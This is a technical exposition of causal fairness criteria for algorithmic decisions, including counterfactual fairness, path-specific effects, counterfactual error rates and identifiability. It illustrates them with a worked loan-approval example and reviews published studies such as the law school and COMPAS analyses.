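Alvarez and Ruggieri simulated 5,000 applicants, including 1,712 women. With k = 15, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women and the new version flagged 288, including all 55. In the 233 additional cases, the bank had rejected 92% of the similar women and 99% of the men with similar features, but only 5% of the men with adjusted features. Those men earned about $10,600 more than the women on average.

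The 55 cases are false alarms for direct discrimination, which is zero for everyone because this bank never uses gender. Most of them were nonetheless statistically significant. Based on the averages that Alvarez and Ruggieri report, the women in these comparisons scored about $224,800 on the bank's formula, just below the cut-off, and the matched men scored about $227,900, just above it. The men were similar to the women but slightly better off, which was enough to produce a gap near the cut-off.

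The same caution applies to the comparison with counterfactual fairness, which compares only the woman with her male counterfactual. That test flagged 376 women. When Alvarez and Ruggieri included the woman and her counterfactual in the two groups, their method flagged the same 376 and 44 more. They conclude that a model can be counterfactually fair and still discriminate in borderline cases. But with a tolerance of zero, a single rejection among the 16 women flags a case if the bank approved all 16 men. One of the extra cases they list has exactly this difference, which is not statistically significant. In others the gap is much larger, up to 75 percentage points.

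The method can also treat a combination of attributes as S. A non-white woman may face discrimination that neither white women nor non-white men face. Alvarez and Ruggieri find that testing for gender and race separately misses some of these cases. This matters in Europe because, they explain, EU law recognises discrimination on several separate grounds but not discrimination that arises only from their combination.

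In terms of PC fairness, the method changes gender along every causal path, including the one through salary. It therefore flags women whom the bank rejected for a low salary, even if a court would accept salary as a legitimate reason. With individual indirect discrimination, we can leave that path out.

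## Counterfactual fairness: all paths, one person's known features

If we keep a person's full profile in O and put every causal path into π, including the one through income, we get counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a predictor counterfactually fair if

P(ŷ_s | s, x) = P(ŷ_{s′} | s, x)

for every group s, every set of features x, every decision ŷ and every other value s′ of S. The left side is the chance of a decision for people with this profile as they are. The right side is their chance if they had belonged to the other group and everything that S influences had changed with it.

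To recover this from the PCE, we use the person's actual group s as the reference value and s′ as the new value:

1. PCE_Π(s′, s | s, x) = P(ŷ_{s′|Π, s|∅} | s, x) − P(ŷ_s | s, x). This is the definition with all causal paths in π, so π̄ is empty.
2. The first term is P(ŷ_{s′} | s, x), because no path carries the reference value.
3. The second term is the observed rate P(ŷ | s, x), because these people already have S = s.

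The PCE is the right side of the 2017 equation minus the left side, so it is zero for every profile exactly when the predictor is counterfactually fair.

### One applicant, two answers

The lender approves 40% of disadvantaged applicants with a poor zip code and a high income (S = 0, Z = 0, M = 1). Under the threshold equations, four in seven of them would have a good zip code if S were 1, as before. All would keep their high income, because the threshold for it rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The lender would then approve 72.9% of them (0.2 + 0.4 × 4/7 + 0.3 = 0.729).

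The gap is 0.329. If each person instead draws separate random numbers for the two settings of S, where they live as a member of group 0 gives no information about where they would live as a member of group 1. This applicant would then have a good zip code with probability 0.7 and a high income with probability 0.6, like anyone else in group 1. The changed rate would be 0.66 and the gap would be 0.26. Both models fit the same data, because we see each person under only one setting of S.

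| Zip code | Income | Share of disadvantaged applicants | Gap, threshold equations | Gap, independent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Low | 42% | 0.429 | 0.56 |
| Poor | High | 28% | 0.329 | 0.26 |
| Good | Low | 18% | 0.400 | 0.36 |
| Good | High | 12% | 0.300 | 0.06 |
| All | All | 100% | 0.380 | 0.38 |

Both columns have the same average, but the equations determine how it is spread over the profiles. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lender fails for every profile under the threshold equations, but passes for the last profile if the values are independent.

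### The neighbouring notions

Changing one choice at a time gives the other notions for the same applicant, again with the threshold equations:

| Known facts | Paths | Notion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, zip code, income | All | Counterfactual fairness | 0.329 |
| S, zip code, income | Direct only | Individual direct discrimination | 0.100 |
| S, zip code, income | Through zip code only | Individual indirect discrimination | 0.114 |
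| S | All | Effect of treatment on the treated | 0.380 |
| None | All | Total effect | 0.380 |

If a predictor is counterfactually fair for everyone, its total effect is zero. To prove this, we split the population into profiles:

TE(s1, s0) = Σ_{s,x} P(s, x) × [P(ŷ_{s1} | s, x) − P(ŷ_{s0} | s, x)]

Counterfactual fairness makes every bracket zero, so the sum is zero. The proof needs no assumption about hidden common causes. It also shows that if every bracket is within a tolerance τ of zero, so is the total effect.

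The converse is false. Imagine a lender that approves disadvantaged applicants born on odd dates and advantaged applicants born on even dates. If half of each group is born on odd dates, the lender would approve 50% of applicants whether everyone had S = 0 or everyone had S = 1. The total effect is zero, yet changing S would reverse every decision. *Counterfactual Fairness* gives this as the reason for requiring more than a condition on interventions, which alone could hide strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half.

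Counterfactual fairness does not imply zero effects along separate paths either. In the paper's car insurance example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a preference for red is X = αS + βU and the accident rate is γU, where U is aggressiveness. An insurer that predicts accidents from colour alone charges that race more. If it uses colour and race, ordinary regression gives

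(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)S = γU

The formula now includes race only to cancel the influence of race on colour. The prediction is counterfactually fair even though race has a direct effect of −αγ/β, because race has an equal and opposite effect through colour. An insurer that deletes race to avoid direct discrimination also removes this correction.

The cancellation works because colour and race together reveal U exactly. In the loan example, zip code and race reveal only a range for U_Z, which makes exact counterfactual fairness nearly useless to the lender. Let h(s, z) be the approval rate of a lender that considers only race and zip code, and assume the threshold equations:

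- Advantaged applicants with a poor zip code would also have a poor one in group 0, so h(1, 0) = h(0, 0).
- Disadvantaged applicants with a good zip code would keep it in group 1, so h(0, 1) = h(1, 1).
- Of disadvantaged applicants with a poor zip code, 4/7 would have a good one in group 1, so h(0, 0) = 4/7 × h(1, 1) + 3/7 × h(1, 0).

Together these force all four rates to be equal. The same happens if the lender also considers income, so the lender can satisfy the definition exactly only by giving every applicant the same chance.

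The method in *Counterfactual Fairness* feeds the background factors to the predictor. When these factors are uncertain, it reports an average over their likely values. This average can fail the definition even when the underlying predictor satisfies it. For example, if the score is the average of U_Z, disadvantaged applicants with a poor zip code get 0.65, but they would get either 0.35 or 0.85 if they were in group 1.

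### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues illustrated the definition with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's average grade in the first year. They assumed that race and sex influence both earlier grades and the score on the entrance exam (the LSAT), which left no recorded feature that a fair predictor could use as it stands. They compared four predictors on a fifth of the data that they had set aside for testing:

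| Predictor | What it uses | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | What remains of grades and exam score after subtracting the part that race and sex predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | An inferred "knowledge" variable, assumed to be independent of race and sex | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors have errors 5% and 6% larger than Full's. The researchers simulated students from the knowledge model, changed their race or sex, and plotted the predicted grades. Changing race shifted the predictions of Full and Unaware. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had almost no influence on grades or exam scores in the fitted model.

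The simulation assumes the knowledge model is true, as the researchers acknowledge, so it cannot show that the model describes real students. The plots also compare distributions over all students, which tests something like the total effect, and a predictor that treated people as arbitrarily as the birth-date lender could pass this test.

Fair Add assumes that what remains of the exam score is independent of race and sex, but later evidence counts against this. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, repeated the experiment and tested the assumption across four groups defined by race and sex. If the assumption were true, differences as large as those they found would occur by chance with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

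### Influence through justified features

The main objection to counterfactual fairness is that it treats every influence of S as unfair, even along a legitimate path. The lender that looks only at income, for example, approves applicants with probability 0.1 + 0.3M. One in three disadvantaged applicants with a low income would have a high one if S were 1, so the gap for this profile is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10. The lender therefore violates the definition, although income is a justified feature. Chiappa and Gillam raise the same objection using the Berkeley example, where they consider the influence of sex through department choice fair.

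Kusner and colleagues also considered the Berkeley admissions case. They suggest that sex is not a protected attribute in this problem if department choice is free and sex has no other influence on admission. That answer fails if the university also considers sex directly, and for this case they sketched the path-specific version of counterfactual fairness that Chiappa and Gillam later developed.

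In a salary example by Plečko and Bareinboim, one gender performs worse by one unit and the employer pays that gender one unit extra, so changing gender leaves the distribution of pay unchanged. They object that the better performers ought to earn more. Mathematically, this is the same as the insurance example, since a direct effect cancels an effect through a mediator. Most people would accept the cancellation when the mediator is car colour, but many would reject it when the mediator is performance. The two cases differ only in how we judge the mediator, and counterfactual fairness has no way to include that judgement.

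Chiappa and Gillam respond with a path-specific version, which puts only the unfair paths into π. On the grid, this version is in the same row as counterfactual fairness but further left, at individual direct or individual indirect discrimination. If the direct path and the redlining paths are both unfair, π contains both, and the gap for disadvantaged applicants with a poor zip code and a low income falls from 0.429 to 0.329. For those with a high income, the gap stays at 0.329, because under the threshold equations they would have a high income in either group.

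*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) shows how to make a fair prediction for one person in a linear model of college admissions. If only the direct effect of sex is unfair, we keep the applicant's real department choice d and replace s with the other value s̄ in the direct term of the equation. If the influence of sex on department choice is unfair too, we also replace d with

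d − θs + θs̄

where θ is the effect of sex on department choice. In longer chains, a feature may need correcting only because it inherited something unfair from an earlier one. In Chiappa and Gillam's linear example, S influences one mediator unfairly and a second one fairly, and the first mediator also influences the second. They subtract from the second only the part that came through the first.

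The two definitions produce different results in a simulated credit audit from 2026. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* generates 10,000 artificial applicants whose gender affects only their debt ratio and credit score, both of which the institution has declared admissible. The measured violation is 0.06 under plain counterfactual fairness, above the audit's limit of 0.05, and 0.000 under the path-specific measure. The paper treats the first result as a false alarm. However, its equations subtract 50 points from every woman's credit score, and the path-specific measure ignores this penalty because the institution declared credit scores admissible. A reader who doubts that they should be admissible may prefer the plain counterfactual measure.

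Another objection is practical, and Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers it better motivated than most. Suppose customers' prejudice makes it harder for a business owner to succeed. A counterfactually fair prediction leaves out this disadvantage, but the owner will still face it after taking the loan. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction, ranking the rest by the fair one, and using public funds or tax incentives to share the cost of failures. The fair score is then used to rank applicants, not to forecast outcomes, so a bank that needs to know how many loans will fail still has to make the ordinary prediction.

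### Is it the same as demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. Anyone with the data can check it without a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" the same requirement and offer a theorem for each direction of the equivalence.

Their first result is that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, which is correct if the background factors are independent of S. Averaging over the profiles in one group shows that the group's approval rate would stay the same if its members belonged to the other group. Independence then makes that hypothetical rate equal to the other group's real rate. Without independence, the result fails. The company that hires on education alone is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, yet it hires every non-believer and no believers, because education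 influences religion.

In the other direction, they show that any predictor with demographic parity can be "trivially modified" to become counterfactually fair. The modification declares the predictor's output to be the background factor u and predicts u. Changing S while holding u fixed does not change the prediction, so the definition holds. But this u does not cause anything about the applicant. For the lender that uses birth dates, this choice of u implies that approved applicants would still be approved in the other group, whereas rerunning the lender's program with S changed would reject them all.

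Rosenblatt and Witter credit Nilforoshan and colleagues with showing that a predictor with demographic parity can violate counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance. In their own theorem, they can choose the causal model afterwards. That makes the theorem a weak basis for calling the two requirements equivalent, since an auditor wants to know what would happen to real applicants.

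Silva gives a counterexample with exam scores. Let the score X be normally distributed in each group, and let the prediction be the number of standard deviations by which a student's score exceeds their own group's average. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Whether a student would keep the same prediction in the other group depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's scores under the two settings of S. A student at +2 would also be at +2 in the other group if ρ = 1, but at +1 on average if ρ = 0.5. We cannot learn ρ from any data, for the same reason that we cannot use data to choose between 0.329 and 0.26 for our applicant.

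Under some causal assumptions, demographic parity does imply counterfactual fairness. If changing S shifts everyone's score by the same amount, ρ must be 1, and this predictor is counterfactually fair. Silva argues that demographic parity does not guarantee this without the added assumption.

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared predictions for 40 black men in the law school data. Rescaling the predictions within each group preserved the full predictor's ranking of these students, while the predictors from the 2017 paper changed it, which Rosenblatt and Witter see as a defect. Silva replies that nobody should expect a fair predictor to preserve an unfair predictor's ranking. The data are also so noisy that even ordinary regression does poorly at ranking students by their real grades.

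In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) identify three cases in which the causal graph makes counterfactual fairness coincide with a measure we can observe, with a different measure in each case. Two of these measures are equalized odds, which requires equal approval rates across groups among people with the same true outcome, and calibration, which requires that people who receive the same prediction have the same rate of true outcomes in both groups.

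| How S and the outcome became associated | Matching measure | Gap in that measure | Gaps in the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| S affects how the outcome is recorded, as when police record one group's crimes more often | Demographic parity | −0.001 | 0.09 and −0.82 |
| S and the outcome both affect who is in the data | Equalized odds | −0.002 | 0.13 and 0.22 |
| S and the features both affect who is in the data | Calibration | 0.004 | 0.14 and 0.08 |

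The gaps come from counterfactually fair predictors trained on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute and simulated biases. In each case, only the matching measure is close to zero. In the first case, the fair predictor was less accurate than an unconstrained one on the biased data (77% against 83%) but more accurate on data without the bias (82% against 80%). Lower accuracy on biased records may therefore not mean lower accuracy on unbiased ones.

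These equivalences require strong assumptions. S must not share a cause with the features or the outcome. Its association with the outcome must also be "purely spurious", meaning that, given S, only features unaffected by S help predict the outcome. The loan example violates this condition because race affects repayment through income. Anthis and Veitch also assume that no effects cancel exactly, which excludes both the birth-date lender and Silva's exam scores.

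They propose enforcing counterfactual fairness by training a predictor to satisfy the matching measure. The assumption about cancellation is risky here, because such training rewards any combination of features that closes the gap, including one in which effects cancel. Their experiment does not test this, since it starts from predictors that are already counterfactually fair.

### Another reading of "had S been different"

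*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness means little until someone specifies which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours. Every calculation so far has replaced the equation for S and kept the background factors. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps every equation and supposes that the background factors were different.

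The two readings disagree about whether the company that hires on education would have hired a certain believer if she had been a non-believer. If we replace the equation for religion, her education stays low and the company still rejects her. If we keep the equation, she could only have become a non-believer through more education, so the company would have hired her. The readings agree when S has no causes in the model and its background factor is unrelated to the others, provided that we keep those other factors unchanged.

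Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use backtracking to avoid changing S altogether. They hold a person's race fixed, suppose that the decision had been different, and ask what else would have had to differ. This appeals to anyone who doubts that race can be a cause, because it does not require an intervention on race. The calculation has three steps:

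1. Choose which features a person could change, and a distribution that says how likely each alternative is, given the person's actual background factors.
2. Condition on both the real facts and the supposed decision.
3. Use the unaltered equations to read off the features that would go with that decision.

In their hiring example, an employer makes offers to everyone in the majority group but only to minority applicants whose qualification score is above average. Scores follow a standard normal distribution in both groups. If we let scores vary freely and suppose that a person gets an offer, a minority applicant's score must be above zero and averages 0.8, while a majority applicant's score can be anything and averages zero. The employer fails "equality of counterfactual opportunity", which requires these distributions to be the same for both groups. The employer also violates counterfactual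 fairness, but only for profiles with scores of zero or below. Minority applicants with scores above zero would get an offer in either group, so their gap is zero.

PC fairness cannot express this criterion, because the PCE always replaces the equation for S and never conditions on the decision. The criterion depends heavily on which features count as a person's opportunities. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* tests four predictors on the law school data, including a counterfactually fair one and one that predicts at random. When the exam score counts as an opportunity, all four fail. A random prediction cannot favour anyone, so it must fail because students' exam scores are already unequal.

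## Counterfactual error rates: conditioning on the true outcome

Lenders refuse some people who would have repaid and approve others who default, and one group may suffer more wrongful refusals than the other. To examine this, we add the true outcome Y to O, alongside S.

### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a test that compares the groups separately for each true outcome. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if

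P(ŷ | s1, y) − P(ŷ | s0, y) = 0

for both values of y. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for people with the good outcome, here those who would repay. The lender in the loan example fails both tests:

| Applicants | Approval rate, disadvantaged | Approval rate, advantaged | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 32.4% | 69.9% | 37.5 |
| Would default | 19.5% | 54.9% | 35.4 |

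Hardt and colleagues preferred equalized odds to demographic parity because a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, while demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. They also compared lender profits under each criterion, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A lender that used one cut-off for all races would keep 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

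Equalized odds depends only on S, Y and Ŷ, so we cannot use it to determine how a gap arises. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this with two invented worlds. In one, an applicant's financial activity reflects whether they would repay, and the most accurate score uses both that activity and race. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which is related to race, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. Race, repayment and the score have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so no test based on those three variables can distinguish racial profiling from the use of wealth.

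Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, give a starker example about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. In their hypothetical population, race matches another demographic attribute exactly and also determines whether someone has prior convictions. Three classifiers, one using only race, one only prior convictions and one only the other attribute, would therefore make identical predictions. Each would wrongly flag every black defendant who would not reoffend, and would wrongly flag no white defendants. But race affects the first classifier's predictions directly, affects the second's through prior convictions, and has no causal effect on the third's.

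### Three counterfactual error rates

Zhang and Bareinboim therefore split the gap by mechanism. If W contains all the features the predictor uses except S, their definitions are:

- **Direct:** ERd(s0→s1 | s, y) = P(ŷ_{s1, y, W_{s0,y}} | s, y) − P(ŷ_{s0,y} | s, y)
- **Indirect:** ERi(s0→s1 | s, y) = P(ŷ_{s0, y, W_{s1,y}} | s, y) − P(ŷ_{s0,y} | s, y)
- **Spurious:** ERs(s0→s1 | y) = P(ŷ_{s0,y} | s1, y) − P(ŷ_{s0,y} | s0, y)

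In the direct rate, S changes only as an input to the predictor, and in the indirect rate, it changes only where it influences the other features. The spurious rate is the difference that remains between the groups when both have the same value of S. The subscript y means that an intervention also holds Y at its actual value.

They prove that, for any predictor and any causal model,

P(ŷ | s1, y) − P(ŷ | s0, y) = ERd(s0→s1 | s0, y) − ERi(s1→s0 | s0, y) − ERs(s1→s0 | y)

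One of the NIPS reviewers of *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018) found this formula unintuitive because two of its terms run backwards and carry minus signs. It is easier to follow as a series of steps from one group's approval rate to the other's. For applicants who would repay, with the threshold equations, the steps are:

| Whom the rate describes | Approval rate | Change (percentage points) |
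|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged applicants as they are | 32.4% | – |
| The same people, if the lender treats them as advantaged | 48.4% | +16.0 (direct) |
| The same people, if their zip codes and incomes change too | 68.9% | +20.5 (indirect) |
| Advantaged applicants as they are | 69.9% | +1.0 (spurious) |

The third row takes the most work:

1. In the disadvantaged group, 40% have a high income and repay with probability 0.9, while 60% have a low income and repay with probability 0.5. The share with a high income among those who would repay is therefore 0.36/0.66 = 54.5%.
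2. Changing S to 1 raises the income threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, which gives a high income to a third of the others. The share rises to 69.7%.
3. Zip code does not affect repayment, so 70% would have a good one, as in the advantaged group.
4. The approval rate is 0.2 + 0.4(0.7) + 0.3(0.697) = 0.689.

Of the 20.5 points, 16.0 come through zip code and 4.5 through income.

So the gap of 0.375 is the sum of 0.160, 0.205 and 0.010. Zhang and Bareinboim define the rates for wrong predictions, which are refusals in the case of applicants who would repay. The lender refuses 30.1% of advantaged and 67.6% of disadvantaged applicants who would repay, so every sign flips and the parts become −0.160, −0.205 and −0.010.

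We can take the same steps in a different order. The technical report that accompanies the paper proves four versions of the formula, and they give different answers here:

| Order of changes | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's treatment, features, people | 0.160 | 0.205 | 0.010 |
| Features, lender's treatment, people | 0.240 | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| People, lender's treatment, features | 0.160 | 0.233 | −0.018 |
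| People, features, lender's treatment | 0.240 | 0.153 | −0.018 |

The direct part is between 43% and 64% of the gap, for the same reason as before: the product 0.2SZ in the lender's rule.

The term "counterfactual error rate" also has an unrelated meaning. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), the hypothetical change is to the treatment a person receives, not their race. For a defendant in jail, for example, the outcome could be whether they would reoffend if released.

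### A spurious part without a common cause

In the loan example, S shares no cause with any other variable, so the effect of S accounts for the whole gap in approval rates before we condition on repayment. A spurious part appears only after we condition on it.

It comes from leaving out everyone who would default. Before that step, the two groups had the same distribution of background factors. One person in five has a U_M between 0.4 and 0.6, and so would have a high income only if advantaged. These people repay with probability 0.9 if advantaged but 0.5 if disadvantaged. They therefore make up 24.3% of the advantaged applicants who would repay, but only 15.2% of the disadvantaged ones.

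By the head-to-head rule for block sets, holding repayment fixed makes race and U_M dependent, because their arrows meet at income and income influences repayment. Statisticians call the resulting distortion collider bias. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (2020) derives graphical conditions for avoiding it, but comparing error rates requires conditioning on the outcome.

The selection also explains why the spurious part can change sign. If everyone had S = 1, 69.7% of the disadvantaged applicants who would repay would have a high income, compared with 73.0% of the advantaged ones. If everyone had S = 0, the shares would be 54.5% and 48.6%, so the advantaged applicants would do worse. The effect is larger for applicants who would default. With the first order of changes, their gap of 0.354 splits into 0.160 direct, 0.248 indirect and −0.054 spurious.

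The split also depends on the structural equations. If each person's income under S = 1 is independent of their income under S = 0, the same data give 0.160, 0.176 and 0.039 for applicants who would repay, and only the direct part stays the same.

Zhang and Bareinboim train classifiers that keep each of the three parts small. A NIPS reviewer objected that the paper did not explain why anyone should want this. The objection is strongest for the spurious part. This lender did nothing to create the 0.010, and a different order would make it −0.018, so a rule limiting it would regulate a side effect of the comparison.

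### Does the formula return these rates?

In the grid, the counterfactual error rates have O = {S, Y}. For the direct path, the PCE is

P(ŷ_{s1, W_{s0}} | s, y) − P(ŷ_{s0} | s, y)

The original rate differs only in that it holds Y at y by intervention. If Y influences none of the features, as in the loan example, W_{s0,y} equals W_{s0} and the two measures are identical. The indirect rate, like the counterfactual indirect effect, matches the path-specific measure only if π contains every mediated path. If π contains only the paths through redlining attributes, the 20.5 points above become 16.0.

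Holding Y fixed can matter if Y does influence a feature. For instance, a credit record might reflect how reliably someone repays. Whether the PCE still matches then depends on whom we ask about:

- **People with S = s0.** Their features already have the values that go with s0 and y, so the direct rate matches. The indirect rate matches too if we leave every path through Y out of π. Y then keeps the value it has under s0, which for these people is y.
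- **People with S = s1.** The PCE lets their outcome change when S is set to s0, while the original rate does not, so the two can differ.

An example shows how much the original direct rate and the PCE can differ. Suppose that people repay exactly when their income is high, that the credit record shows exactly who would repay, and that a lender approves only advantaged applicants with a good record. For advantaged applicants who would repay, with 0 as the reference value, the original direct rate is 100 percentage points, because it keeps their records good and the decision then depends only on race. The PCE is only 67 points, because one in three of these applicants would have a low income under S = 0, and therefore a bad record, so the lender would refuse them whichever race it used in the decision.

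The indirect term in the decomposition formula also has this problem, because it describes people with S = s0 but uses s1 as the reference value. We can still recover it as a difference between two PCEs that both use s0 as the reference. One includes the direct path and all mediated paths that avoid Y, and the other includes only the direct path. In the loan example, the two PCEs are 0.365 and 0.160, and their difference is 0.205.

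The spurious rate has no cell in the grid because it compares different people under the same setting of S, whereas a PCE compares the same people under two settings.

The notation is also a problem. Wu and colleagues use Y for the decision in the historical data, then replace its equation with the predictor. Taken literally, this leaves no true outcome to condition on. Their row makes sense only in a model that contains both Y and Ŷ, such as the loan example.

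Direct error rates are still related to direct discrimination. Zhang and Bareinboim show that, in their COMPAS graph, the direct effect for the whole population is the average of the direct error rates over all combinations of S and Y. The direct effect is therefore zero if every direct error rate is zero, but it can also be zero when some of them are not.

### The 2018 experiments

Does reducing the overall gap also reduce discrimination? Zhang and Bareinboim tested this on artificial data in which Y influences one of the features. They trained one classifier without constraints, one with half its gap in false positive rates, and one with all three parts halved:

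| Classifier | Gap | Direct part | Indirect and spurious parts together | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.476 | 0.381 | −0.857 | 90.4% |
| Half the gap | −0.238 | 0.620 | −0.858 | 90.4% |
| Half of each part | −0.238 | 0.191 | −0.430 | 90.1% |

(The fourth column follows from the formula or from the published parts.) Halving the gap raised the direct part from 0.381 to 0.620 and barely changed the other parts. The classifier reduced the disparity by adding more direct discrimination in the opposite direction.

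The published numbers are inconsistent with the equations in the Zhang and Bareinboim technical report. Under those equations, 41% of people have S = 0 and Y = 0. If the false positive rate were at least 0.476 higher in that group, predictions would be wrong for at least 19.5% of the population, so accuracy could not exceed 80.5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is.

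In the loan example, suppose a lender ignores race and approves applicants with probability 0.3 + 0.2Z + 0.3M. Among those who would repay, it approves 13.5 percentage points more of the advantaged group. The lender can close this gap and satisfy equal opportunity by deducting 0.135 from every advantaged applicant's probability of approval, but this introduces direct discrimination of −0.135.

Limiting other causal measures does not control the parts of the error gap either. In a second simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim limited the natural indirect effect to 0.05, but the indirect part of the gap among people with Y = 1 was 0.07. When they instead limited the effect along all causal paths to 0.06, the direct part was −0.102 and the indirect part was 0.096, so the two nearly cancelled.

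They also used court records from Broward County to predict reoffending over two years, comparing black and white defendants who did not reoffend. An unconstrained classifier that used race, demographics and prior convictions was 74.6% accurate and had a gap of −0.077. Constraining the gap shrank it to −0.005 and lowered accuracy to 73.7%. By the paper's coding, the negative sign means fewer false alarms for black defendants, whereas ProPublica found the opposite for COMPAS itself.

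Zhang and Bareinboim could not estimate the direct part for these classifiers because their method requires observed variables that block every non-causal path between S or Y and the features. No such set exists here because prior convictions influence reoffending, so Zhang and Bareinboim dropped that feature. Without it, the direct part was −0.066 for an unconstrained classifier, 0.015 for one with a constraint on the gap, and −0.001 for one with a constraint on the direct part. The last classifier's accuracy was 72.1%, down from the original 74.6%, but the drop reflects both the constraint and the removal of a useful feature.

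They did not need to discard it. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary. The direct part here describes white defendants who did not reoffend, with "white" as the reference value. These defendants' features already have their reference values, so we only need to change the entry for race and rerun the classifier. This works with prior convictions included and even with hidden common causes, which a NIPS reviewer thought likely in these data. The indirect and spurious parts require further assumptions.

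### When the outcome itself reflects discrimination

All of these measures assume that the recorded Y is the person's true outcome, but reoffending data, for instance, may include only the crimes that police detected. *FairBalance* (2021) lists dependence on correct labels as a major limitation of equalized odds, and Hardt and colleagues themselves advise scrutinising the outcome variable carefully. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested how wrong labels affect training by changing positive labels to negative for part of the disadvantaged group. The resulting models recognised far fewer of that group's true positives, and the mislabelling did more damage than underrepresenting the group in the data.

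Equal opportunity can partly withstand such errors. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider labellers who wrongly mark randomly chosen positive members of the disadvantaged group as negative. They prove that the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data can be the best classifier for the true data. Equalized odds does not have this property.

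The loan example shows why. Suppose a clerk randomly picks half of the disadvantaged applicants who would repay and records them as defaulters. The other half have the same mix of zip codes and incomes as the full group, so the gap among recorded repayers stays at 37.5 points and its direct part at 16.0. But the recorded defaulters now include people who would repay, whom the lender approves more often, so the gap among recorded defaulters falls from 35.4 to 29.1 points.

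The proof requires that the labels not be too noisy, that the advantaged group be large enough, and that both groups have the same true rate of good outcomes. The loan example fails the last condition, because 74% of advantaged and 66% of disadvantaged applicants would repay. The labeling errors must also be random. If the clerk mislabels half of the disadvantaged repayers with poor zip codes and nobody else, the measured gap among repayers shrinks to 34.3 points, although the lender has not changed.

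Another difficulty is that banks see repayment only for loans they approved. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity for past borrowers and still be unfair to applicants in general. If earlier loan officers were stricter with one group, the borrowers from that group are unusually strong candidates. A cut-off that treats those borrowers equally is too strict for the rest of the group. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the cut-off for the disadvantaged group was always higher than it would have been with complete data. They propose giving more weight to borrowers who resemble the missing applicants, which requires the features of every applicant.

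Even perfectly recorded outcomes may result from earlier discrimination. In the loan example, under the threshold equations, 8% of disadvantaged applicants would default but would repay if they were advantaged. They make up almost a quarter of the disadvantaged defaulters. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would refuse all of them and still satisfy equalized odds, even though race would have a total effect of 0.08 on its decisions. Whether this is unfair depends on whether we hold lenders responsible for unequal incomes, which we can't determine from error rates.

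Makhlouf and colleagues describe a related criterion, "individual equalized counterfactual odds", that does count these applicants. For people with features x and S = s0, it requires

P(ŷ_{s1} | x, s0, y_{s1}) = P(ŷ_{s0} | x, s0, y_{s0})

The left side covers people who would repay if S were s1, and the right side covers those who would repay if S were s0. PC fairness cannot express this requirement, because a PCE conditions both of its terms on people's actual outcomes.

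## Which notions can be computed from data, and bounds for the rest

The loan calculations so far assumed that we know the structural equations for the lender's applicants. A real auditor has records of past decisions and, at best, a causal graph. An effect is identifiable if the records and the graph together determine its value. Otherwise, at least two models with the same graph produce the same data but give different values for the effect, and an auditor can't tell which model is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

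Whether a PCE is identifiable depends on π and O, the two choices that define each notion, and on whether the graph contains hidden common causes.

### Bows, kites and w graphs

Suppose race and the lender's decision share a hidden cause. The graph has an arrow S → Ŷ and a dashed double-headed arrow between the same two variables, which together look like a bow. We know only that half the applicants belong to each group and that the lender approves 28% of the disadvantaged and 66% of the advantaged.

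Under do(S = 1), the advantaged half would keep its approval rate, which contributes 0.33 to the total. The data don't show how the lender would treat the other half, so the overall rate could be anything from 0.33 to 0.83. Likewise, the rate under do(S = 0) is between 0.14 and 0.64. The total effect is therefore between −0.31 and 0.69. In a bow graph with two groups and two possible decisions, this range is always 1 wide and contains zero, so the data can never prove that S has an effect.

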